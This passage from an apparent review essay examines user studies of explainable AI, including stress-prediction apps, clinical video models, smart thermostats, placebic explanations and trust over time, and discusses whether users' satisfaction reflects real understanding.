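About nine in ten students therefore preferred to have an explanation, which seems to count against the third view, but they mostly used the explanations to think about themselves. One student realized that skipping morning exercise was stressful. Others used the reports to remember what they had done that afternoon, or to choose activities that might calm them down. Some preferred categories such as "social activity" because these left them to work out for themselves which conversation had upset them.

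Kim and colleagues measured stress, trust, perceived accuracy and opinions of the explanations. In interviews, they also asked students how they understood the algorithm, but they did not test whether students could explain how it worked or predict its output. The study therefore doesn't show how much students learned about the algorithm, though their comments suggest that some of it remained obscure. Some found it unconvincing that the same activity appeared as a reason for different stress levels. They would have been less puzzled if they had known that in a model like MindScope's, which combined many decision trees, the same input can raise or lower a prediction depending on its value and the other inputs.

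The students did judge the app's accuracy well. On average they estimated that it was right 60% of the time, and its predictions matched their own reports 64% of the time. This isn't surprising, since they had checked most of the predictions. But accuracy may be the most useful thing to know about a system like this, and people can learn it without understanding decision trees.

### Whether they learned anything true

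It is harder to say whether the students learned anything true about their stress. They rated it as low in 61.5% of their reports during the prediction phase, so an app that always predicted "low" would have been right only slightly less often than MindScope. Such an app would also have been wrong whenever their stress was higher, so agreement isn't the only thing that matters. When MindScope was wrong, its prediction was too low about three times as often as too high. The students also gave their own ratings after seeing the prediction, and some may have just gone along with it.

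Students might have learned false things about themselves from MindScope's explanations. One student had assumed that going out was relaxing, but noticed lower stress on days with less walking and considered traveling only by car as an experiment. Testing the idea was sensible, but the explanations listed the measures that had pushed a prediction toward its result, and a measure can help to predict stress without causing it. Someone who walks more on exam days, for example, will seem to find walking stressful even if the exams are the cause. Students needed to understand at least this difference between prediction and cause to learn about their own stress from the app.

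Students' scores on a standard stress questionnaire did fall by about 3 points out of 40 in the first ten days, before the app had predicted or explained anything, but they did not change significantly afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from recording their stress four times a day, or from something unrelated to the app, like the end of a busy month at university.

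The detailed explanations also made some students trust the app less, because the behavior described didn't match what students remembered. When students marked an explanation as unhelpful, the app sometimes asked why. In 100 of the 118 answers, students said the analysis was incorrect, and in only five they said it was too trivial. *Identifying Explanation Needs* lists this kind of loss of trust as a risk of explaining, since an explanation can reveal flaws in a system that people had thought was perfect. But those students were right to be doubtful, because MindScope did little better than always guessing "low".

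### What the clinicians wanted to see

Mistakes can do much more harm in a hospital, so clinicians might want a full account of how a system works. The developers of a Norwegian system for predicting cerebral palsy assumed they would. Their model estimates an infant's risk of the condition from a three-minute video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of the developers, during which three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

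The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The system gave the first infant a risk of 1%, and the clinicians, who weren't worried about that infant, shrugged and asked nothing.

The model also gave the second infant a 1% risk, but this time the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike". The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three agreed. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the predicted risk for every five seconds of the recording.

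With the third infant, the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. They could then decide for themselves whether the system's assessment was sound. The graph worked in much the same way for most of the other infants, and the clinicians did not ask for technical details of the model. They wanted evidence they could check against their own judgment, and Sporsem and colleagues conclude that trust did not depend solely on explaining the system's inner workings.

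The eighth infant was a harder test because the system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch on the child.

The study supports the third view up to a point. Even experts making serious decisions were content without a structural model of the system. But they still wanted to know something about each prediction, and spent time replaying videos to learn it. They were also unusually well equipped to do this. The hospital let the team reveal a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always had their own opinion to compare it with. A parent would not know what to look for, even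 though the same graph would show them where to look.

Sporsem and colleagues also describe a risk they call an illusion of understanding. The graph shows when the predicted risk is high, but not which movement the model is responding to. The clinicians saw a clenched fist in those seconds and could naturally assume that the model had detected it too. If they believe the system reasons as they do, they may trust it too much, or blame themselves when it disagrees. The study followed how the clinicians came to trust the system, but with nine infants it couldn't show whether that trust was justified. Two of the paper's four authors were also participants, though the other two collected and analyzed the data.

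### When mistakes stop being cheap

Critics of the third view can accept its numbers and still object that they change. Hanne asked her first question when the system disagreed with her. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, households using Squid largely ignored its log until they had a reason to look for tampering. The stakes also affect what people ask. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people who thought a system was risky wanted to know the intentions behind its use, which they wouldn't have learned from a lesson on the algorithm.

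A defender of the view can answer that people should look things up when they need to. This worked for Maya, who checked Squid's chart when her room was oddly cold. It also leaves people alone the rest of the time, which is what Bunt's diarists seem to have wanted. But it only works if the system has kept the relevant information and people can understand it when they first need it. Maya had already had two training sessions and at least three weeks to get used to the chart.

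The answer also works less well for systems that learn, because their owners correct them all the time, often without meaning to. Sam could reverse each of his test temperatures on Squid in seconds, but each one also trained the model. Someone who doesn't know that such a system is learning will judge a mistake without considering its effect on later decisions.

### People who don't know they are wrong

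A more serious objection is that people with a wrong theory don't know that they need an explanation. The people Bunt interviewed weighed the effort an explanation would take against the benefit they expected from it. Carl expects no benefit because he thinks he already knows that his thermostat copies the neighbors. The office worker who believed that managers set their screens by hand had no reason to ask how the system made its estimates. Neither would have written in a diary that they wanted an explanation, so the other 93% of entries may include some by people who had misunderstood a system without noticing.

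The office worker's mistake seems harmless enough to leave uncorrected. She still took red to mean "busy", and probably knocked on the door at much the same times as everyone else. The argument for leaving a mistake alone is less convincing for the couple in Kruusimagi's study, who blamed chance or a fault when their heaters came on. They were heating an empty home, and with that explanation they had no way to prevent it.

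So the disagreement is partly about whether people can judge the value of an explanation they haven't read. Researchers could test this by giving the explanation to a random half of the people who declined it and comparing how well the two groups do. Neither Bunt's study nor MindScope made this comparison. The 2012 study of AuPair came fairly close, because participants got the extra lesson at random, whether or not they would have asked for it. The lesson didn't make them significantly more satisfied with their playlists. This favors the third view, though satisfaction is an awkward measure of the benefit, since someone with a wrong theory can still be content.

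## Whether satisfied users are users who understand

An owner can be satisfied with a system without feeling that she understands it. She can also say she understands it well (felt understanding) but get little right when somebody tests her (demonstrated understanding). If ratings did track what users knew, researchers could replace the drawings, prediction tasks and coded transcripts with a one-page questionnaire at the end of each deployment. The three views would also be easier to compare, because people who think use teaches could cite owners who feel they understand their thermostat better after a month, and people who think most users don't need to understand could cite owners who are content.

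### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate their understanding of everyday machines. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding would look like on the scale. After rating the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

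People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A functional model is largely knowledge of a procedure, so Ana is probably about right when she says that she can work the thermostat. People tend to be wrong about claims like Carl's, that he knows how it picks a temperature. Answers to a questionnaire item such as "I know how to use this system" therefore deserve more trust than answers to "I understand how this system works".

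People may take the second item to mean the same as the first. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Ana could honestly give herself 6 out of 7, meaning only that she never has trouble getting the flat warm.

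People may also believe they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. If so, a thermostat's owner might feel she understands the device because it has an explanation page, even if she has never opened the page. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving the page to half the households in a deployment, then comparing the ratings of people who had the page but never opened it with the ratings of people who didn't have it.

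Trying to explain one device apparently makes people less confident that they understand others too. In the second experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated their understanding of six devices, then either explained one of them or copied out a description of a bedroom, and then rated all six again. Among people who explained a device, ratings fell by 0.36 points for that device and by 0.44 for the others. Ratings also fell by 0.19 among people who only copied the text, so some of the fall comes from being asked twice. The usual account of the illusion, that trying to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it, is therefore incomplete.

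A participant who lowers her rating during an exit interview has become less sure of herself, but she hasn't necessarily found a mistake in her theory of how the thermostat works, so the researcher still has to ask her what she thinks it does.

### Rating an AI before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a website where people apply for loans. A model made of 100 decision trees had predicted each applicant's risk of missing a payment, and a table showed 16 applicants at a time. Red cells marked details that had raised the predicted risk, and blue cells those that had lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could load more applicants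 or invent one and see what the model predicted.

Each colored cell explained part of a single prediction, and participants had to work out the model's general behavior from many such cells. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
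|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group already rated themselves above the middle of the scale before seeing an explanation. Explanations raised their ratings further, and neither writing an account of the model nor taking the test lowered the ratings significantly. Their ratings fell by a full point only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. The people on video calls spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes versus 3.8), and many lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write down what they had learned. Writing down a theory seems to reveal its weaknesses only to people who make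 an effort.

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing would average about 1.9 correct answers (6 ÷ 5 + 2 ÷ 3). The video group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned a little.

These scores don't prove that the earlier ratings were too high. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant knowing which details mattered most relative to one another, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the values interacted. A person could truthfully claim a 4 and still put an applicant in the wrong band, because that takes more than knowing what matters most. The participants' own revised ratings are better evidence for the illusion. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the video group rated themselves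 lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's one-point drop is about five times the drop among Meyers's text copiers, so repeated rating can't account for it.

The study can't show whether the explanations gave people false confidence. Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may have reflected a real gain in knowledge.

In most deployments, people never find out how well they have understood the system. AuPair's untaught listeners became more confident over five days, but their test scores did not improve. They took the test twice and never saw their results, so they had little reason to revise their opinion of how well they understood the system. Chromik's online participants were in a similar position before the last stage.

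### Explanations with nothing in them

A stricter way to check whether satisfaction tracks understanding is to give some people a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no new information about the decision. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tried this with 189 people in the United States. The task was to decide when someone should start taking Social Security, the country's public pension, and almost none of the participants considered themselves experts on the subject. Starting at 62 gives a person more years of payments, but waiting until 70 makes each payment larger. The best age depends on how long the person will live, whether they are married, and the size of their own and their spouse's benefits.

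Participants first had seven and a half minutes for ten practice cases. After each case, they all saw the best filing ages and how many years off they had been. One group of 63 got only this feedback, a second group of 63 also got placebic text from an "AI agent", and a third group of 63 got informative text. For a single person who should wait, the placebic text said that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative text explained that the person would live a long time and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. For some couples, it explained that the spouse with the smaller benefit should file at 67, because spousal benefits stop growing then.

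Participants then completed ten test cases without any text from the agent. They earned a bonus for each choice, and the bonus shrank by a quarter of its full value for each year of error.

| Text after each practice case | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

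People who had read the informative text made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read the placebic text (p = .0025). Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who had read nothing (p = .073), but they earned significantly larger bonuses than that group (p = .036). The two measures can differ because the bonus mostly rewarded getting close, and a choice that was four years off earned nothing, the same as one that was eight years off. These last two p-values fall on either side of .05, but they are too close together for that to mean much. Informative text probably helped a little compared with no text, and people may have learned much of what they knew from the correct answers that everyone saw.

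The placebic and informative groups were similarly satisfied with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues could rule out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale (p = .048). A researcher with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the informative text, even though it taught people something.

The satisfaction score was the average of three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. Somebody can enjoy an agent without claiming to have learned from it. The results were less clear for statements about learning. The informative group rated the explanations as somewhat more helpful for understanding the cases, but the difference could have been chance (p = .091), and the researchers couldn't show that the groups were equal either.

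Those ratings were also somewhat related to performance. People who made smaller errors thought the explanations had helped more (a correlation of .32 in size) and were happier with the practice section (.39). These correlations account for about 10% and 15% of the variation in ratings. But unlike people filling in a typical exit questionnaire, these participants had already seen their error and bonus after each test case. They may have inferred from a poor score that the practice hadn't prepared them, much as Chromik's participants lowered their ratings once they saw their results.

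The experiment tested participants' knowledge of a task, not of a learned model. The correct answers came from a public pension calculator, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and participants learned when to claim a pension. The thermostat equivalent would be learning how to save money on heating rather than how the thermostat builds its schedule. The experiment also had no test before the practice section, so the informative group may have had some of its advantage from the start.

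### Whether empty explanations please people

People who saw placebic text were about as satisfied with the practice section as people who saw no text, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be more satisfied.

Earlier placebic experiments, reviewed in the same paper, also had mixed results. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, people trusted a healthy-choice recommender more when it gave reasons, and empty reasons raised trust as much as real ones. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree with an AI more often than no explanation did. But Liu found in 2021 that such explanations increased trust only when people believed a human had supplied them, and Lee and colleagues found much the same for perceived bias in decisions about removing online comments. Nourani and colleagues found in 2019 that confidence differed between people who saw meaningful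 highlighting on pictures and those who saw meaningless highlighting.

People can evidently tell an empty explanation from a real one in some circumstances. Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. That would fit Squid's households, who mostly ignored the log until they had tampering to look for. It also suggests that an empty explanation might satisfy users through weeks of trouble-free use, but not on the first cold night. The experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review compared groups on trust, agreement and confidence. A deployment that gave one group placebic explanations could test whether people eventually notice that their thermostat's explanations are empty.

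### Reading more into an explanation than is there

Even a true and informative explanation can leave people with false beliefs, because they may take it to cover more than it does. Suppose Ben's thermostat displays "You turned the heating up at this hour on each of the last five weekdays." He could easily conclude that the thermostat needs five days to learn a pattern, when it might need only three.

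In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured this in an online study with 200 people. They used four kinds of accurate explanation, including one that showed how much weight each input had and one that showed the smallest change that would have produced a different result. For each explanation, participants judged statements about what it showed and statements about what it left open. For example, the smallest change that would get a loan approved does not reveal which input matters most to the model, though it may seem to.

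Xuan's participants understood the lists of input weights and the diagrams of the model's decision boundaries best, but they also read too much into them most often. Their confidence was a decent guide to whether they had understood what an explanation showed, but those who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits. If they had rated the explanations for clarity in an exit questionnaire, they might well have given the highest marks to the ones that misled them most.

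In a follow-up study of how this happens, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer. When they didn't, participants often made a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from it without noticing. One kind of chart showed how an applicant's score would change as a single input varied, and people took features of the curve as evidence of the input's importance.

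Giving people more explanations, either on a dashboard or through a chatbot that picked a suitable one for each question, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. The good results that Zhang and colleagues got from a chatbot in 2025 may therefore not extend to such mistakes. Their participants could ask about whatever confused them, but people who have read too much into an explanation aren't confused, so they may not think to ask.

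Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation a person is looking at can answer her question. If it can't, the chatbot tells her why and offers another that can. In an online study with 316 people, this significantly improved their ability to recognize conclusions that an explanation didn't support. Ben would learn that the message about five weekdays doesn't give the minimum, and then see the rule.

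The MindScope student who considered giving up walking and the clinicians who matched a clenched fist to the risk graph may have read too much into their displays in the same way, and they had no chatbot to correct them.

### Explanations that show people the faults

Satisfaction can also fall when people see more of how a system reaches its decisions. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine using a program to sort their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. They had trained the program on only 16 emails, so it was right about three quarters of the time. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. Some could also give feedback by correcting the program's label or naming words it should use.

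People who saw the highlighted words were more frustrated, trusted the program less and were less willing to use it, while those who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. The most pleasant version of a poor program was therefore one that accepted corrections but showed no explanations.

Smith-Renner and colleagues predicted that people would be frustrated by faults they could see but not fix. Their results only partly support this. Highlighting increased frustration about as much among people who could give feedback as among those who couldn't, and in their comments people mostly complained that the program wasn't good enough. One wrote that it hadn't highlighted "the best words in many cases". The highlighting itself may have been partly to blame, since it could pick out a word that pointed to the other sport. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a program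 that was right 94% of the time, highlighting had no significant effect on frustration.

So a low rating can mean that an explanation helped users see a system's flaws. The program was bad at sorting email, and people who could see its reasons were more willing to reject it. MindScope lost some of its users' trust for a similar reason when it gave detailed explanations. Designers who chose among explanations by satisfaction alone would tend to drop the ones that revealed a real weakness.

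The same experiments also revealed a misconception that satisfaction scores would not have revealed. In the first, 60 people had no way to give feedback, so the program could not have learned anything from them. The researchers showed them an email the program had already mislabeled and asked how it would label the email now. Of the 60, 53% thought it would choose the right label. Seventeen wrote that the program would learn from its mistakes, and only about eight pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Being asked about the same email again may have suggested to some people that something had changed. Similar beliefs appeared in the second experiment, in which people rated their understanding of the program at 5.5 out of 7 on average. Highlighting raised that rating slightly but had no significant effect on how much people expected the program to improve.

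Squid's users made the opposite mistake: they forgot that they were training a system that did learn. Both groups had watched their system make decisions, but were wrong about whether it would decide differently next time. A questionnaire could detect either mistake with one factual question, such as "Will what you did today change what it does tomorrow?"

### What satisfaction is still good for

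Satisfaction still matters. An owner who dislikes her new thermostat may put the old one back, and then she will learn nothing more about the new one. If people learn a system's logic by living with it, they have to be willing to keep it. Smith-Renner and colleagues similarly argue that programs that give no explanations and take no feedback may be the least frustrating at first, but can't improve and will probably fall out of use.

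Researchers can also learn things from users' satisfaction that they can't learn from a test. If a household scores full marks on how Squid works but hates using it, the design has failed by most people's standards. For someone who thinks that most users don't need a structural model, satisfaction may be nearly all that matters. Ana wants a warm flat and no trouble, and if she says she has both, a researcher has little to correct.

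But this defense applies only to what people can judge for themselves. Ana knows whether she is comfortable, but not whether the thermostat heats the flat on afternoons when it is empty, or whether a cheaper schedule would suit her equally well. She is content partly because she doesn't know these things.

### Tests of prediction can mislead too

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that a common alternative to ratings, testing whether people can predict what a system will do, can also lead designers to choose the wrong design.

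Two experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of each meal was above a certain percentage. The AI was right three quarters of the time. It explained its judgments with photographs of four similar meals for half the meals, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognized for the other half. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

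| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Kind most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either kind | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI had made a mistake | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

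The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations. But when people made their own judgments, they caught far more of the AI's mistakes if they could see the similar meals. Most of them still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, so their ratings favored the less helpful explanation. People felt they understood slightly better with explanations than without (3.84 and 3.67 out of 5), but this feeling was about the same for both kinds, so it didn't reflect the difference in mistakes caught.

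Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differ because people avoid mental effort when they can. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can just accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that people did this more often with the ingredient lists, which took more work to check. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, the participants saw a simulated AI for about ten minutes, and it was wrong about only a quarter of the meals.

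In a follow-up, the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. Talking through each decision probably made them study the explanations more closely. An exit interview requires the same kind of effort, so it may make people sound more attentive to a display than they were at home.

This criticism applies less to a test at the end of a deployment than to one in a laboratory. By then, people have had weeks to read or ignore the explanations, and the test measures what they learned. Shymanski and colleagues add that the right measure depends on the purpose, and that a test of understanding makes sense when understanding is the goal. Such a test still won't show whether people will use what they know in everyday use of the system. For instance, knowing how the writing assistant worked didn't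 help people catch its mistakes.

Squid's second phase came closer to the kind of test that Buçinca and colleagues want, because the households had to make real decisions about a system in their own homes. Klara and Maya could have rated Squid equally satisfying, but only Maya realized that she might be the cause when a needle was in the red.

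## Why the studies disagree and what two weeks can show

After four weeks with SmartThermo, most users who had an opinion could say what their thermostat was learning from. After a similar time with the screens outside their managers' doors, five of the eight office workers still had the wrong idea of how the screens worked. The first result suggests that people learn a system by using it, and the second suggests that they don't. But the two studies differed in nearly everything else as well. The table compares the five deployments in which researchers asked people how the system worked. (MindScope and Bunt's diary study mainly looked at other things.)

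| System and year | Length | People | How it decided | Training | Could users correct it? | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office door screens, 2007 | 6 weeks | 8 | Weighed several inputs; no longer learning | None | No | Inputs shown or hidden, 4 people each | Five interviews |
| AuPair radio, 2012 | 5 days | 62 | Compared music by its sound and by words describing it | 15 minutes on controls; half had 15 more on how it worked | Yes | Extra lesson or none, at random | Same test twice |
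| SmartThermo, 2016 | 4 weeks | 30 households, 20 with a learning version | One straight line from price to temperature | No lesson reported | Yes, and reset it | Three designs | Exit interview |
| Room heaters, 2017 | About 5 months | 5 in 3 homes | Estimated when each room would be occupied | Very little | Only the temperature | Graph in two of the homes | Diagrams and interviews |
| Squid, 2024 | 7 weeks, 3 of them in ordinary use | 18 in 10 homes | Five straight lines from price to temperature | 30 minutes, plus videos; 30 more before the last four weeks | Yes, and reset it | None | Interviews |

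### Why thermostat users seemed to do better

The thermostats were simpler, since SmartThermo used one input, the energy price, while each manager's model weighed several. But the room heaters of 2017 also followed an easy rule, warming a room when somebody was usually in it, and only one of the five people living with them worked it out. SmartThermo displayed the price on its home page, whereas the heaters' app never explained that occupancy controlled the schedule. Simplicity probably helps only when people can see what the system is responding to. Even seeing the inputs wasn't enough in the office, where half the staff saw the most important ones and did no better than the rest.

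Thermostat owners could also correct their system, while the office workers could only watch. Corrections let users test their ideas about a system, but they don't always improve understanding. AuPair's listeners could make them too, and five days of doing so didn't raise the untaught group's scores. The SmartThermo study provides better evidence because its two learning designs shared an algorithm and a settings page, and Alan and colleagues assigned households to the three designs in rotation. The time-of-day theory was more common with the indirect design, which hid the learned temperature for an hour, so people may learn more from a correction when they see its effect at once.

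A lesson can't be the whole explanation either, because Squid's users had one and SmartThermo's apparently didn't.

What people believed beforehand may matter more than any of these. Before the screens went up, Tullio and colleagues asked the staff how they decided whether to interrupt a manager. They checked whether the door was closed, then listened for talking, and if they heard any, they considered who was in there and what the conversation was about. They would interrupt a chat about last night's football but not a business call. The system could detect talking, but not the door, the visitor or the topic. So the staff already had a detailed and sensible theory of when a manager was free, but most of it was wrong as an account of how the system worked. SmartThermo's users can't have had much of a theory about heating that follows a half-hourly price, and some of those who misunderstood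 it described something like an ordinary heating timer.

The researchers also judged people's accounts by different standards, which probably explains a good part of the gap. The studies disagree less about what people learned than their conclusions suggest. Thermostat users got credit for understanding if they said that the temperature depended on price and that the system learned from their adjustments. For the office workers, the researchers compared whole theories of how the inputs fitted together. The office workers did reasonably well by the thermostat standard, naming about two correct inputs each, and more than half thought that the system used patterns or averages from the past. Few thermostat users would have met the office standard, since hardly any of them could explain how a new adjustment combined with earlier ones.

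The five deployments differ in at least seven ways, so several explanations will always fit their results. Testing those explanations separately would take an experiment that changes one thing at a time, and its designers would have to decide how long to run it.

### How long people take to settle

People tend to be keen on a new technology at first and then lose interest, which researchers call the novelty effect. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) reports that health trackers and smart speakers became less appealing as the novelty wore off, but some learning games didn't. For an intelligible system, novelty can bias a short study in either direction. In her first week, an owner may open explanation pages that she will never look at again, so the study overstates how much people read. She is also still learning the system, so the study may understate what she will eventually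 know.

Long and colleagues tried to find out when this early period ends. They recruited 12 computer-science researchers to write opening posts for social media threads about technical topics, using a seven-step system built on a large language model. The system took them from a topic through everyday examples and anecdotes to a draft, and they could see and edit the instructions it sent to the model. Each person used it in ten sessions of about 20 minutes over three weeks.

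After the seventh and tenth sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they fully understood the process and, if so, when they had reached that point. Eleven of the twelve participants named a session between the third and the sixth. The average was 4.27 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use. The other participant never reached that point. The system relied on everyday examples, and his topics, which were in theoretical computer science, had no obvious ones.

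Participants recalled that it took them an average of 4.27 sessions to feel they understood the system. They said that by then they could anticipate what it would produce, but nobody tested their predictions. They were also unusually well qualified, and only one had never used a large language model.

Novelty didn't seem to wear off within the three weeks. People rated the system's usefulness at 5.47 out of 7 before they felt familiar with it and 6.32 afterwards. They came to value being able to edit the instructions, while their ratings of the seven steps didn't change. But Long and colleagues' 57 "before" sessions include all ten from the man who never felt familiar with the system. It suited his topics badly, so he may have lowered the "before" average.

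The study also reports that people's mental models stayed the same, but it measured these by the labels people would apply to the system, such as "tool", "content generator" or "co-pilot". Someone could learn a great deal about how a thermostat works and still call it a tool, so this finding is weak evidence about the soundness of people's mental models.

Hours of use or numbers of interactions may be a better guide than weeks. Squid's households made about 31 adjustments each in three weeks. If each adjustment took half a minute, that is about 15 minutes, much less than the 1.4 hours Long's researchers needed. The comparison is rough because the households also felt the results all day, but it shows how little deliberate use three weeks can include.

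Resets further reduce how much of a system's learning users see, because a household that keeps resetting its thermostat can spend four weeks watching it start learning again. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* reports that people with SmartThermo's direct design made fewer than three adjustments on average before resetting what it had learned, and people with the indirect design made fewer than 13. Squid's users made more than 28 during the ordinary phase.

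### People who lose interest or leave

A longer study gives people more practice, but they may use the system less as the study goes on. Alan and colleagues cite later work by Yang and Newman, who found that people interacted with their smart thermostat less over time and missed opportunities to save energy. Households in the Squid study edited their heating schedules about five times each in the first three weeks and never in the last four. They may have lost interest, or they may have got the schedule right.

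People also drop out. Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, ran a seven-week pilot with one session a week. Of the 75 people who took part, 13 completed it. Dropout on that scale can look like learning. If people who understand a system are more likely to stay, the average score rises as the others leave, even if nobody's own score changes.

The researchers cut the main study to seven working days and replaced a prize lottery with payments that partly depended on performance. Each day, their 171 participants read a text and took a quiz on it, helped by an assistant called PLANT that picked out the passages to study. PLANT was a simulation whose recommendations the researchers wrote themselves, so they could decide exactly when it would fail. For about half the participants, it gave a bad recommendation on the fourth day. Some people in each half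 could also read a short description of how PLANT supposedly worked, and those among them who got the bad recommendation received an explanation of the fault.

The description made no significant difference to trust on the first day, or later among people whose assistant never failed. The bad recommendation did make a difference. On the fourth day, average trust was 74 out of 100 among people who had received it and 87 among the others. PLANT then worked properly again:

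| After the bad recommendation | Trust on day 4 | Trust on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation of the fault | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Without one | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Zafari and colleagues predicted that trust would recover more with an explanation. They conclude that the results didn't support this, since the two groups' trust on the fifth day did not differ significantly (p = .19). That conclusion seems too cautious, because the prediction was about the size of the recovery, which did differ significantly between the groups (p < .05).

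It's less clear that the explanation was responsible. The same message also told people that the developers had fixed the fault, and the other group wasn't told this. That reassurance alone might have restored their trust, which the study could have tested by including a group that received only the reassurance.

The experiment shows that a week is long enough to see trust fall and recover. It can't show what people learned about the system, because the researchers measured trust and satisfaction but never tested understanding. In interviews, some participants still didn't understand how PLANT worked after reading the explanations. Others wanted explanations to be available even if they never opened them.

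Other recent work also focuses on trust. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) tracked the trust of 53 people over several weeks of a visual search task. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. Individual cases can still differ from that average, as in PLANT's first three days, when the explanation made little difference.

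### How many people

Few researchers in this field explain their sample sizes. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published from 2012 to 2022. They accepted any reason decided on beforehand, including a calculation, a rule of thumb or a shortage of money, but found none in 88.2% of the papers, including all 27 that were purely qualitative. In 68.2% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about users or people in general.

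The second figure depends on a strict rule. Peters and Carman classed a paper as too general if its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion contained a single broad claim about its findings, however careful the rest was. Writing "users prefer" instead of "participants preferred" could be enough. Some of these papers were probably only loosely worded. But better wording wouldn't fix another problem. Of the 152 studies of lay users, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background.

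Squid's researchers knew of this review and discussed their own sample size. They had wanted 20 households from social housing, but couldn't recruit them. They also had to finish before the weather warmed up and people turned their heating off. They recruited 18 people, more than the median of 11 in the eight earlier qualitative studies of lay users that they found in the review's data.

None of the 18 showed a wrong theory of what Squid learned from. How common could such a theory still be among users in general? Suppose a share *p* of all users hold it, and each participant is an independent draw from those users. The chance that none of the 18 holds it is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves reasonably possible:

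*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) = 0.153, or about 15%.

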